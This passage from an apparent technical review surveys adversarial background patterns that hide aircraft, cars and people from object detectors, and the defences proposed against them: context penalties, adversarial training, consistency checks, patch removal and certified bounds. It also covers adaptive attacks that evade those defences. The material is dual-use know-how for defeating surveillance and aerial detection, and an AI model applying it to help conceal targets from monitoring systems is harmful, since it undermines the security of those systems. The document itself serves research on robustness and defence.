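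Later methods keep the pattern under the target but change what it is trained to do. In *Fooling Aerial Detectors by Background Attack via Dual-Adversarial-Induced Error Identification*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2024) train a background to make the detector mistake real targets for ground and parts of the pattern for objects of a chosen class. They use the outlines of targets in the training images to place the background beneath the targets without covering them. This fixes the mismatch that had forced CBA to train with its patches beside the targets.

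Phantoms can reveal the attack to an analyst who looks at the image, but they can also help it fool a system that only counts aircraft, because the total doesn't change if five aircraft vanish and five phantoms appear.

*ColorFD*, by a separate group, reran this attack digitally with a measure that phantoms don't inflate. On 407 aircraft in 100 images, the dual-error method hid 77% from a YOLOv3 model, 78% from a YOLOv5 model and 95% from Faster R-CNN, compared with 70%, 59% and 89% for APPA. Those percentages include aircraft that the detector gave another label. Random noise raised the share of missed aircraft to only 3–11%, but that noise was in small patches on the aircraft, so the comparison doesn't show what an untrained background would do.

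A brightly coloured sheet on a grey apron is easy for people to notice. To make the pattern less conspicuous, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) add two terms to the loss in their method, BAVC, presented in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*. One term matches the pattern's style to that of the nearby ground, and the other keeps the whole pattern similar to the original background.

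Concealing the pattern limits how strong the attack can be. In the street photograph, letting each background value move by 0.5 lowered the logit of the person's box by 4.6. If the pattern has to stay within 0.1 of the ground's own colour, the same approximation gives a drop of only 0.9. Yan and colleagues describe their aim as a balance between concealment and strength. Woo and Lee describe another 2025 method, which balances strength against area by searching for Pareto-efficient background patches, meaning that no other patch found is both smaller and more effective. DE2PA splits the patch between two detectors and aims to make the attack transfer to others.

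### From a tabletop to an airfield

The model aircraft are credible stand-ins in that detectors trained on photographs of real aircraft recognised them, with average confidences between 0.71 and 1.00. The attacks therefore suppressed detections that the models would normally trigger. The team also varied the lighting and camera angle, and reports that no aircraft on a sheet scored above 0.2 in those photographs.

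Size is harder to scale. At 1:400, a 40-metre airliner is 10 centimetres long, and a sheet 10 centimetres square under it represents 1,600 square metres of printed ground. Eighteen such sheets would represent 28,800 square metres, about four football pitches. A satellite pixel 30 centimetres wide corresponds to 0.75 millimetres on the table. If the test camera records finer detail than that, the detector receives a sharper pattern than it would from orbit. There is also almost no air between the camera and the tabletop target. Haze over a real airfield would reduce contrast and weaken the pattern in proportion. Chen and Chu add that outdoor tests are harder to interpret because researchers can't control cloud and light.

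Nearly all the evidence on adversarial backgrounds under aircraft comes from papers with overlapping authors at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. *ColorFD* independently checked part of this evidence, but only on digital images. Its own physical test used a fixed camera and four alloy model aircraft, with printed patches placed on the aircraft rather than around them.

The only full-size tests of a background pattern used strips around two cars, and the effect was smaller than in the tabletop tests. This doesn't contradict the tabletop results, because the strips covered only 1.9 square metres in total and left most of the surrounding ground visible. A 6 by 4 metre sheet under a car would show about 16 square metres of pattern, eight times as much, and would cost far less to print than one for an airliner. Laying an untrained sheet of similar colours beside it would provide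 the control missing from both the outdoor and tabletop tests.

Even a sheet that worked at full size would protect only a parked aircraft. Once the aircraft taxis away, the pattern no longer surrounds it, and the sheet remains visible on the ground.

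## Defences that limit or check the use of context

Some defences train the detector to depend less on pixels outside the object, so that an attacker who controls those pixels gains less. Others use context to check the detector, adding a second program that compares each detection with the rest of the scene and raises an alarm when something doesn't fit. Researchers have tested both mainly against small patches and faint noise, so most of what follows about full backgrounds is inferred from how the defences work.

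### Penalizing influence from outside the box

Saha and colleagues developed a defence called Grad-Defense alongside their corner-patch attack. Their network with 1×1 filters had blocked the attack but lowered accuracy by 17 points. Grad-Defense keeps the network's structure and adds a penalty during training when a detection depends on features outside its own box.

Take a detection with confidence $y$ and box $B$, and let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in layer 16 of YOLOv2. The program computes

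$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}, \qquad L_{grad} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

The first quantity measures how strongly the detection depends on each position, the second turns these values into shares that sum to 1, and the third adds up the shares inside the box. For example, if a layer has four positions, with dependences of 6 and 2 inside the box and 1 and 1 outside it, the shares inside are 0.6 and 0.2, so the loss is −0.8. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the detection depends on nothing outside the box. Training adds this loss to YOLO's usual one with equal weight. Because the formula takes absolute values, it also counts features outside the box that lower the score, but the team's heat maps leave these features out.

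The team compared Grad-Defense with several other ways of training YOLOv2, and tested each resulting detector against new universal patches made to attack it.

| Training method | mAP, clean | mAP, universal patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Out-of-context objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on gradients at the input pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
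| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.5 |

Grad-Defense recovers 8.6 of the 20.6 points lost under attack and lowers the score on clean images by less than one point. The benefit varies by class, with average precision under attack rising from 29.7 to 50.9 for aeroplanes but only from 65.2 to 67.1 for people.

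A full background would probably get around much of this protection. The penalty acts on positions in layer 16, and by the receptive-field rule given earlier, each position contains information from a window of the image 166 pixels wide. A position at the edge of the dog's box therefore takes in about 83 pixels of pavement, all of which the penalty treats as "inside". A full background always covers this margin, while a patch in a distant corner seldom falls within it.

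The penalty also limits only the share of influence that comes from outside the box, so the total outside influence may not fall. For example, if the dependences in a layer add up to 10 and 40% lie outside the box, the outside total is 4. Training could cut the share to 10% while the sum grows to 40, and the outside total would still be 4. Nobody seems to have tested Grad-Defense against a perturbation that covers the full background, which would show how much these gaps matter.

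### Training on objects in the wrong place

The out-of-context method changes the training images instead. It cuts an annotated object out of one photograph, pastes it at the same position in another and blurs its edge. It also deletes the labels of any objects that the pasted one covers. The resulting images show objects in unusual places, such as a sofa in a field, so a detector trained on them learns to rely less on the surroundings.

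The patch lowers the resulting detector's score by 5.3 points, less than half the drop with Grad-Defense. But the detector scores 11 points lower than Grad-Defense on clean images, so it still scores lower under attack.

On clean images, 11 of the 20 categories lose more than 10 points of average precision. Chairs fall from 64.9 to 44.5, birds from 77.2 to 59.5 and cows from 85.8 to 68.2, while aeroplanes and dining tables hardly change. Surroundings should help most when the object gives weak evidence. Suppose a blurred shape looks equally like a bottle or clutter. If bottles are four times as common as similar clutter on dining tables, a detector that uses the table as context can assign an 80% probability to the bottle, compared with 50% without the table.

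Some of the loss may come from the pasting, which hides parts of real scenes and leaves artefacts. Grad-Defense avoids nearly all of this loss. However, a detector with Grad-Defense still loses 11 points to a patch in the corner, so it is still using context, and avoiding the loss doesn't show that context is unimportant.

Training on misplaced objects may be the more relevant defence when the perturbation fills the whole background. Random noise backgrounds alone lowered most detectors' scores in the COCO tests, so part of the damage came simply from replacing the background. A detector trained on misplaced objects should lose less from that replacement, but it would still not have been trained on patterns computed to lower its scores.

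### Blacking out the background during training

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, go further and remove the surroundings altogether. They study cars seen from above, using the side-street footage on which Du and colleagues tested their roof sheets and paper strips. They had only 780 training images, too few for most adversarial training.

ARMOR first fine-tunes YOLOv3 on the ordinary images. It then trains on copies in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and each car carries a patch of random pixels. Training on these copies alone teaches the detector to treat anything not black as a car, so a third phase mixes the original backgrounds back in.

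The table shows what each step contributes. Confidence is the average objectness score over the real cars, and AP is average precision. The attacker fits a roof patch to each version of the detector.

| Training so far | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | AP, clean | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
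| Black backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Original backgrounds mixed back in | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Black backgrounds raised confidence the most, from 0.25 to 0.59, even though the attack was on the car rather than around it. The shortcut caused false detections all over the background, which lowered average precision, and the third phase removes this shortcut. In further tests, a stronger version of the roof attack lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold of 0.5.

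Wang and colleagues also tested ARMOR on patches around the car, which are closer to a background attack, and it kept a confidence of 0.78. But those patches came from Du and colleagues' earlier work and targeted an undefended detector. Wang and colleagues did not fit new ones to ARMOR because that would have taken over 600 times the resources needed to fit a roof patch. The result therefore shows that ARMOR resists off-object patterns made for another detector, but it gives little evidence of how ARMOR would handle patterns fitted to it.

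Removing context may also have lowered ARMOR's confidence on images with motion blur and no attack. Its confidence in the cars was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector with ordinary fine-tuning. A detector would be expected to need the surrounding street more when the car itself is blurred, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing context.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training computes attacks while the detector is learning and trains it to give the right answer anyway. For a detector with weights $\theta$, it looks for

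$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the detector's output on the attacked image, $y$ the true labels, $L$ the detector's loss, and $\Delta$ the set of perturbations that the defender prepares for. The inner maximum is the attack, and finding it for every batch takes a lot of compute.

Saha and colleagues got poor results from this method. The corner patch lowered the score of their 30-step version by 20.0 points, nearly the same drop as for the undefended detector, and that version started from a lower score. The 2,000-step version did worse still after almost six days of training. Its clean score of 64.01 suggests that the detector had not finished learning, so this is weak evidence against the method in general.

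*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by using each gradient twice, once to improve the attack and once to improve the detector. Training a Faster R-CNN on COCO took 44 hours on eight graphics cards. During training, each labelled box has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random position inside it. The patch's side is about 28% of the box's diagonal, or 63 pixels for the person in the street photograph, whose box is 100 × 200 pixels. The method divides the patch into 64 tiles and keeps the 32 with the strongest gradients. It also adds faint noise of at most 4/255 to the entire image.

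The tests used three attacks on person detection. AdvPatch places a patch on the body, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the person's clothes. Each attack was fitted to the detector under test. The figures are average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only (an earlier method, AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
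| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

On unattacked photographs of pedestrians, precision fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. The method also helped DN-DETR, a detection transformer, raising its score from 2.8 to 56.8 against AdvCaT but only from 0.3 to 16.8 against AdvTexture.

All the test attacks were on the person, so PBCAT has no result for a perturbation that lies only outside the object. In training, however, the faint noise also covered the background. Adding this noise to the patches raised the AdvTexture score from 1.6 to 24.9, and selecting tiles raised it further. Training on faint noise thus helped against a strong pattern over a large area, which is some reason to expect it to help against background perturbations too.

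However, in the linear approximation, moving each background value by 4/255 has only about a thirtieth of the effect of moving it by 0.5. *AdROD* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, gives another reason for caution. It reports that adversarial training works when the attack resembles the one used in training but weakens when the attacked class or the type of patch changes.

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on images whose full backgrounds are perturbed. Li and colleagues found that larger patches made PBCAT less robust, and they guess that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. A perturbed background leaves the object intact, so it shouldn't cause that problem. A harder problem is that training on a few universal perturbations gives little protection against new ones, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for classifiers.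 The defender would have to keep computing new backgrounds throughout training, as PBCAT does with patches.

Another approach tries to avoid the trade-off between performance on clean and attacked images by giving the detector different weights for each. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes RobustDet, in which a small network estimates whether the image is adversarial and selects the filter weights accordingly. RobustDet scored higher than two earlier forms of adversarial training on both kinds of image. According to Wang and colleagues, RobustDet needs a large dataset and training from scratch.

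### Checking each region against the scene

The second strategy keeps context and uses it to check for attacks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li and colleagues observe that a fooled detector often reports an object that is out of place, such as a speed limit sign at a pedestrian crossing. Their system, SCEME, runs alongside Faster R-CNN and checks every region that Faster R-CNN's first stage proposes.

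SCEME treats the regions as points in a network, with one more point for the whole scene. Each region receives information from the scene and from the other regions, whether they show the same object, another object or background, and adjusts its own features in response. SCEME then records a context profile for the region,

$$x = [\,r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}\,]$$

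where $r$ contains the region's own features and the four $\gamma$ vectors record how strongly the other regions and the scene changed them.

For each class, the team trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An auto-encoder trained only on normal "dog" profiles rebuilds those well and others badly. At test time, SCEME passes each profile to the auto-encoder for the class the detector assigned, and raises an alarm if the rebuilding error is large.

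To catch hiding attacks, the team added an auto-encoder for "background". If an attack makes the detector label a region containing a dog as background, that auto-encoder receives a profile full of dog features and rebuilds it badly. The defence works only if the detector's first stage still proposes a region around the dog. It nearly always did in the tests, because the team left out attacks on the first stage. They stated that none existed, but Li, Bian and colleagues had published one in 2018 that used background patches.

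The team measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For hiding attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.968 to 0.984 across the two datasets and two kinds of perturbation.

Context contributes little to these excellent results, since the region's own features alone already gave an AUC between 0.954 and 0.976. SCEME seems to catch a hidden object mainly because the region still looks like an object to the auto-encoder, not because an object is missing from the scene. The perturbations also stayed inside the object's box, so SCEME drew its context from clean surroundings. A background attack perturbs those surroundings instead and leaves the object's box clean.

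### Checking the list of objects

SCEME depends on the internals of Faster R-CNN, but *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a check that needs only the detector's output. The check divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each detection into a "word" made of its class and grid cell, such as "dog, bottom left". The 20 classes of PASCAL VOC give 180 possible words. A language model called SCENE-BERT learns which words occur together.

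To check an image, the program masks one word at a time and uses the model to score how well that word fits the others. The image's score is the lowest of these. A boat between two stop signs gets a low score. A hidden object leaves no word to test, so the check can detect it only if the remaining objects look odd without it.

This makes hiding attacks much harder to catch than wrong labels. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, the AUC was 0.88 for wrong labels and 0.74 for hidden objects. SCEME reached 0.95 for hidden objects when scored on whole images. On COCO, SCENE-BERT's AUC for hidden objects fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing. Yin and colleagues explain that COCO images contain more objects, an average of 7.7 against 2.3 in VOC, so removing one makes little difference to the rest. They left out images with a single object, where the check has nothing to compare.

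### Attacks that keep the scene consistent

An attacker who knows about a consistency check can try to satisfy it. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked SCEME in three steps. They first computed faint noise that fooled the detector. They then worked on the context profiles alone, looking for small changes that the auto-encoders would rebuild well. Finally, they adjusted the noise until the image produced both the false detections and the altered profiles. The steps are separate because the detector and the auto-encoders are separate networks, so the attacker can't compute one gradient through both.

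SCEME's alarm was set to flag 10% of clean images, so a camera that checks one image per minute would give about 144 false alarms a day. The table shows the results for hiding attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Attacks that hid the object | Of those, caught by SCEME | Hidden and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary attack | 98.6% | 69.9% | 29.7% |
| VOC, adaptive attack | 98.6% | 12.8% | 86.0% |
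| COCO, ordinary attack | 97.3% | 88.8% | 10.9% |
| COCO, adaptive attack | 90.8% | 24.5% | 68.6% |

On VOC, SCEME flagged 12.8% of the adaptive attacks and 10% of clean images, so its alarm was almost worthless against these attacks. The attacker also doesn't need SCEME's weights. When the team developed the attack on their own copy of the system, trained on different images from a similar source, it still hid 85% of objects, and SCEME missed 87% of those cases.

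Yin and colleagues also tried changing only the pixels inside the target's box. This made it much harder to give objects false labels, but the attack still hid 89% of targets, and a similar share of those escaped the check. They conclude that hiding an object generally doesn't violate the context, whereas giving it a false label does and forces the attacker to change other parts of the scene to match.

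Two attacks by another overlapping team make those matching changes. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) adds "helper objects". To make a detector label a bird as a table, the attack also makes it label a second bird as a chair, because tables and chairs often occur together. The attack was tested on DETR, which the attackers hadn't used in training. On VOC, with noise of at most 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, helpers raised the share of objects that DETR gave the intended false label from 14.4% to 34.0%. Helpers with random labels raised it to 28.0%, so most of the gain came from changing other objects at all rather than from choosing labels that fit together. None of the attacked detectors ran a separate consistency check.

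Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, added such a check. It accepts a list of detections only if every pair of classes in it has appeared together in the training images. The attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, and uses a table of how often each class can be turned into each other class to help choose the most promising consistent set of labels. At the same noise level, 44% to 53% of attacks on three unseen detectors succeeded and passed the check, compared with 24% to 31% when the attacker ignored context.

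Both attacks change labels, so neither tests hiding. However, Cai and colleagues' pairwise check cannot catch a pure hiding attack. The check accepts a list of detections if every pair in it is acceptable, and removing detections from such a list leaves only acceptable pairs.

### Empty lists and hostile surroundings

There appears to be no published test of SCEME or SCENE-BERT against a full background perturbation, so their behaviour can only be inferred. The easiest case to predict is a single object, such as the bottle in front of the LED screen. If the detector misses the bottle, its list of detected objects is empty. SCENE-BERT's published procedure starts with a score of 1.0, meaning perfectly consistent, and lowers it for each word that fits badly. An empty list contains no words, so the score stays at 1.0.

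A defender could treat an empty list of detections as suspicious, but security cameras often film empty car parks at night, and aerial images often show aprons without aircraft. The check would have more evidence to use on crowded images, but it would be least needed there, because the background attack seemed weakest on such images in the COCO tests.

SCEME should be better at detecting the attack because it works on features instead of labels, and its "background" auto-encoder has learned from ordinary photographs. A screen filled with the trained pattern would probably give many regions strange profiles and set off the alarm. But a harmless mural or an unusual poster would also set it off, and the alarm wouldn't show which objects were hidden.

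An adaptive attacker could also add the rebuilding errors to the loss when training the background:

$$L_{total} = L_{hide} + \mu \sum_i e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the error for region $i$ and $\mu$ is the weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. *ADC* made this kind of compromise work with noise of at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. A background attacker can change every pixel outside the target by any amount, and those pixels supply most of what SCEME would use to judge the scene. But the attacker can't directly control the target's own features, which SCEME relied on most to catch hidden objects. A test would have to determine whether the pattern can disguise those features from the auto-encoder as well as from the detector.

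## Defences that remove or bound the perturbed region

A defender who can find the perturbed pixels can erase them before the detector runs, without changing how the detector uses context. Such defences assume that the perturbed region is small, that it looks unusual, and that the rest of the scene is still usable once it is removed. A patch in the corner of a photograph usually meets all three assumptions. A perturbation that covers the full background is not small, and erasing it leaves only the objects.

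### Blurring and patch detectors

Saha and colleagues tested two simple defences against their universal corner patches, which had lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. One was to blur every image with a 7 × 7 Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This raised mAP under attack to 71.53, recovering about three quarters of the loss. They then trained new patches with the filter applied at randomly chosen training steps, which lowered mAP to 53.25, slightly below the score without the defence.

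Blurring fails because an attacker can compute gradients through it. If $B$ is the blur written as a matrix and $g$ is the gradient of a score at the blurred image, the gradient at the original image is $B^{\top} g$. For a symmetric filter, $B^{\top}$ is also a blur, so training with this smoothed gradient produces a patch made of broad shapes, which pass through the filter. The smoothness term in Lian and colleagues' loss already favours broad shapes in their backgrounds, so blurring would probably not weaken those backgrounds much.

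Saha and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell whether an image contains a patch, and it flagged 98.27% of attacked images. They then added a term to the patch's training loss that rewards a "no patch" answer. The classifier flagged only 5.54% of the new patches, which still lowered mAP to 57.66, less than 1.5 points higher than with the original patches. A defender could keep retraining the classifier on new patches, but the team left that to later work.

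### Finding the region and blacking it out

*Segment and Complete* builds part of that contest into its defence, SAC, which works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network estimates each pixel's probability of belonging to a patch.
2. The program marks every pixel with a probability above 0.5.
3. It compares the marked area with squares of set sizes, up to 125 pixels wide for COCO, and fills in every square that matches closely enough.
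4. It blacks out the result and runs the detector.

During training, SAC also attacks its segmentation network, so the network learns to find patches designed to escape it. On COCO, a 100 × 100 patch cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4. SAC restored it to 45.0, or to 44.0 when the attacker trained the patch against the whole pipeline. Without the training attacks and the square matching, mAP against patches trained this way was 18.7. JPEG compression had the same weakness as blurring, and its mAP fell from 37.2 to 18.0 once the attacker allowed for it.

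SAC depends strongly on the patch being small, as its square matching shows. To measure the mismatch between the marked area and a candidate square, SAC counts the pixels that belong to only one of them and divides by the square's area. If the network misses 1,500 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch and wrongly marks 500 outside it, the mismatch is 0.2. The allowed mismatch has to stay below 1, because an image with no marks has a mismatch of 1 with every square.

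Suppose an adversarial background covers 80% of a 416 × 416 image and the network correctly marks all 138,445 of its pixels. The mismatch with even a 125 × 125 pixel square is at least 7.9, so SAC finds no matching square and treats the image as clean. A variant for other shapes also keeps the network's raw marks, so it could still black out the background, but only if the network recognised a pattern many times larger than the patches it was trained on.

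*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to need no training on patches and looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings. It slides a window over the image and calculates the mutual information between neighbouring windows, which measures how much the pixel values in one reveal about those in the next. It also resaves the image as a JPEG at several quality levels, because regions from different sources change by different amounts. PAD combines the two measurements into a heat map and keeps the hottest part. It then outlines every region in the image with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, and blacks out those that lie mostly in the hot part.

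Jing and colleagues write that PAD sets no limit on the proportion of the image that patches cover, but its heat threshold seems to impose one because it is a fixed percentile of each image's heat values. With a hypothetical threshold at the 80th percentile, about 20% of the image would count as hot, however much of it the attacker controlled. If Segment Anything outlined a background covering 80% of the image as a single region, at most about a quarter of that region could be hot, so PAD would probably not remove it.

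PAD could even help the attacker. In front of a full background, the target is the region that doesn't fit its surroundings, so PAD might black it out. Camera tests by Zheng and colleagues give this some support, as they found that PAD tends to mistake people for patches.

NutNet avoids this problem by comparing parts of the image with what a generative model has learned from clean photographs, instead of with their neighbours. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a defence of this type that uses an autoencoder to reject individual blocks that are unlike its training data. A garish pattern is unusual wherever it appears, so such a check could in principle reject the whole background and leave the target on black.

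Blacking out a background that an autoencoder flags as perturbed would help the detector. In Lian and colleagues' COCO tests, random noise reduced YOLOv5x's mAP by less than a quarter as much as the trained background did, though black may work better or worse than noise. It would be harder to defend against an attacker who trains the background to look ordinary to the autoencoder, but this restriction would probably weaken the attack, as concealment does for patterns on the ground.

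### A comparison on people carrying patches

Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 11 detectors, using patches placed on people. The table gives the average precision for "person" with five of them, first as a mean over all attacks and detectors and then for the worst combination.

| Defence | What it treats as suspicious | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
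| SAC | Areas its network has learned to recognise as patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| PAD | Regions unlike their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | Regions unlike clean photographs | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| DIFFender | Regions that a diffusion model finds unusual | 56.2 | 12.0 |

SAC was easy to bypass when the attacker knew about it, which contradicts the small drop that *Segment and Complete* reports. The two studies used different patches and attack methods, and a defence's own adaptive test shows only that one attack failed. PAD was the most robust, probably because Segment Anything is a large model that is difficult to attack through gradients. But PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car or a live camera.

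In the benchmark, these defences also located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them. This is partly because a large patch on a person covers much of the person, so little of the person remains to detect once the patch is erased. A background pattern covers none of the target, so erasing the pattern leaves the target visible.

### Repainting the region

Purification replaces suspicious pixels with plausible ones rather than black ones. *DisPatch* predicts a mask of the perturbed region, then fills it with harmless content using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. DIFFender also uses a diffusion model. Zheng and colleagues found DIFFender less vulnerable to adaptive attacks than NutNet because DIFFender's output is partly random, so the attacker's gradient changes between runs.

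When an inpainting model fills in a small patch, it can use the surrounding scene. If the mask covers 80% of the image, only the objects remain, and the model must generate everything else. The new background might be one the detector associates with such objects, or one that makes it miss them, as Zlotnikov and colleagues' swapped backgrounds did. The model might also add objects that were never there. Inpainting can help only if the defence has already found the right mask.

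### When the pattern covers a large area

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how patch area affects Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), a defence proposed by Yu and colleagues that caps unusually large values inside the network and doesn't need to locate the patch. The patches started at 10% of the area of the person's box, which would be about 45 pixels wide for the 100 × 200 pixel box in the street photograph. At that size, Faster R-CNN scored 37.3 without a defence and at least 53.0 with FNC, even against patches trained to defeat it. When the team made the patches 1.5 times as wide, covering 22.5% of the box, FNC no longer helped against patches trained to defeat it.

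This fits the earlier suspicion that a large pattern doesn't need extreme feature values. However, the patches were still on the person, and because they were larger, they covered more of the person.

The team then trained a texture for full-body clothing against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one undefended, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. They printed the texture, sewed a shirt and trousers from it, and filmed two people turning around in them. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the person.

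| Defence | Clothes trained on the undefended detector | Clothes trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (masks areas with unusually dense detail) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi (repaints areas with unusually dense detail) | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard (a trained patch detector) | 96.1% | 96.1% |

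The clothes also defeated SAC and NAPGuard. On all four sets of clothes in the study, the detector scored exactly the same with either defence as with none, so the defences apparently never changed a result in front of the camera. Both were trained to find patches, and a patterned outfit doesn't have the size or outline of a patch. The attacker left seven of the nine defences out of the training, so didn't have to prepare for each one separately.

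A background pattern is easier to defend against than patterned clothes in one respect, because blacking it out would leave the person whole. In computer-rendered tests with harmless random textures, SAC lowered the detector's average precision from 88.5 to 48.5, presumably because it blacked out the clothes and much of the person with them. The results still show that a defence which works on small patches can fail completely on a larger pattern, so success against patches is poor evidence of protection against a full background.

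### Guarantees for a patch of limited size

Certified defences are proven to work against every pattern within stated limits, rather than tested against known attacks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees a correct prediction despite the patch, from certified detection, which guarantees a warning.

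DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Mittal, promises that the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm. It runs an ordinary detector next to a network whose features each depend on a window of only 33 × 33 pixels. That network maps where objects seem to be, and the system raises an alarm if a cluster on the map has no matching box. A patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

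features in each direction, where $r$ is the window width and $s$ is the distance between windows. With a 32-pixel patch and windows 8 pixels apart, that is 8 × 8 = 64 of the map's 2,304 features. The proof assumes the worst about those 64 and checks whether the others would still trigger the alarm.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) aims to recover objects hidden by an adversarial patch. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out one side and then the other, which makes 120 runs. It adds any objects found in these runs to the detections from the full image and merges duplicates. If some mask removes the entire patch, the detector's output on that masked image can't depend on the patch. An object found there will also survive the merging if its box fits well enough.

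Certified recall is the share of all real objects for which the proof succeeds. The table compares the two defences, using the same underlying detector, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. A "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object, and an "over" patch overlaps the object's box.

| Dataset and defence | Patch far away | Patch near | Patch over |
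|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

For 58.9% of the VOC objects, no pattern on a distant patch covering 1% of the image can hide the object from ObjectSeeker. The proof does not cover the other objects, which may or may not be vulnerable. Distance helps because a mask can remove a distant patch without also removing part of the object. The guarantee is modest, since a box with the right label counts even if it covers only a very small part of the object.

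ObjectSeeker lowers average precision on clean images by about one point. On attacked images, Zheng and colleagues measured 69.2 for ObjectSeeker and 87.4 for NutNet, using YOLOv3 and a single patch. NutNet did better in this test but offers no guarantee against other attacks.

### Why 1% says nothing about 80%

A 416 × 416 image might have a person in the middle and a 1% patch, about 42 pixels wide, in the top left corner. ObjectSeeker's fourth vertical line lies 54 pixels from the left edge. When ObjectSeeker blacks out everything to the left of this line, it removes the patch and keeps 87% of the image, including the whole person. The masked image is the same whatever pattern the attacker puts in the patch, so if the detector finds the person in it, changing the pattern cannot change that detection.

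If the attacker controls 80% of the image and leaves a clean square 186 pixels wide around the person, perturbed pixels touch all four edges. ObjectSeeker's largest left-hand mask stops 13 pixels short of the right edge, leaving 13 fully perturbed columns uncovered. The same happens from the other three sides, so none of the 120 masks removes all the perturbed pixels. The proof relies on a masked image with no perturbed pixels, so it fails for every object, whatever the pattern looks like.

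When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall for far and near patches barely changed. This does not show that the defence would work against a perturbed background, because each test used a single patch that a mask could remove from one side, while a background surrounds the object. They also tested two patches of 0.5% each, using pairs of masks. On 200 images, certified recall was 51.7% for far patches but only 24.6% for near ones. They state that nobody can certify a defence against an attacker of unlimited capability.

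Later work hasn't removed the limit on area. *CertMask* (2025), a defence for image classifiers, allows any pattern at any location but assumes a single rectangular patch of known size.

### What could work against a full background

No published study appears to test any of the following ideas against a perturbation that covers the full background. Only additional sensors have been evaluated experimentally as a defence, and that experiment included no attacked images.

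The most direct defence is to cut the object out and classify it alone, so that the background cannot affect the result. But this requires the object's location, which the detector is supposed to find. Without it, the defence could try every possible location. Combining four of ObjectSeeker's masks, one from each side, leaves a rectangle visible, and 30 lines in each direction allow 189,225 different rectangles. Some would lie entirely inside a large target, but running a detector on all of them is impractical, and a rectangle that fits inside a person contains little more than a torso.

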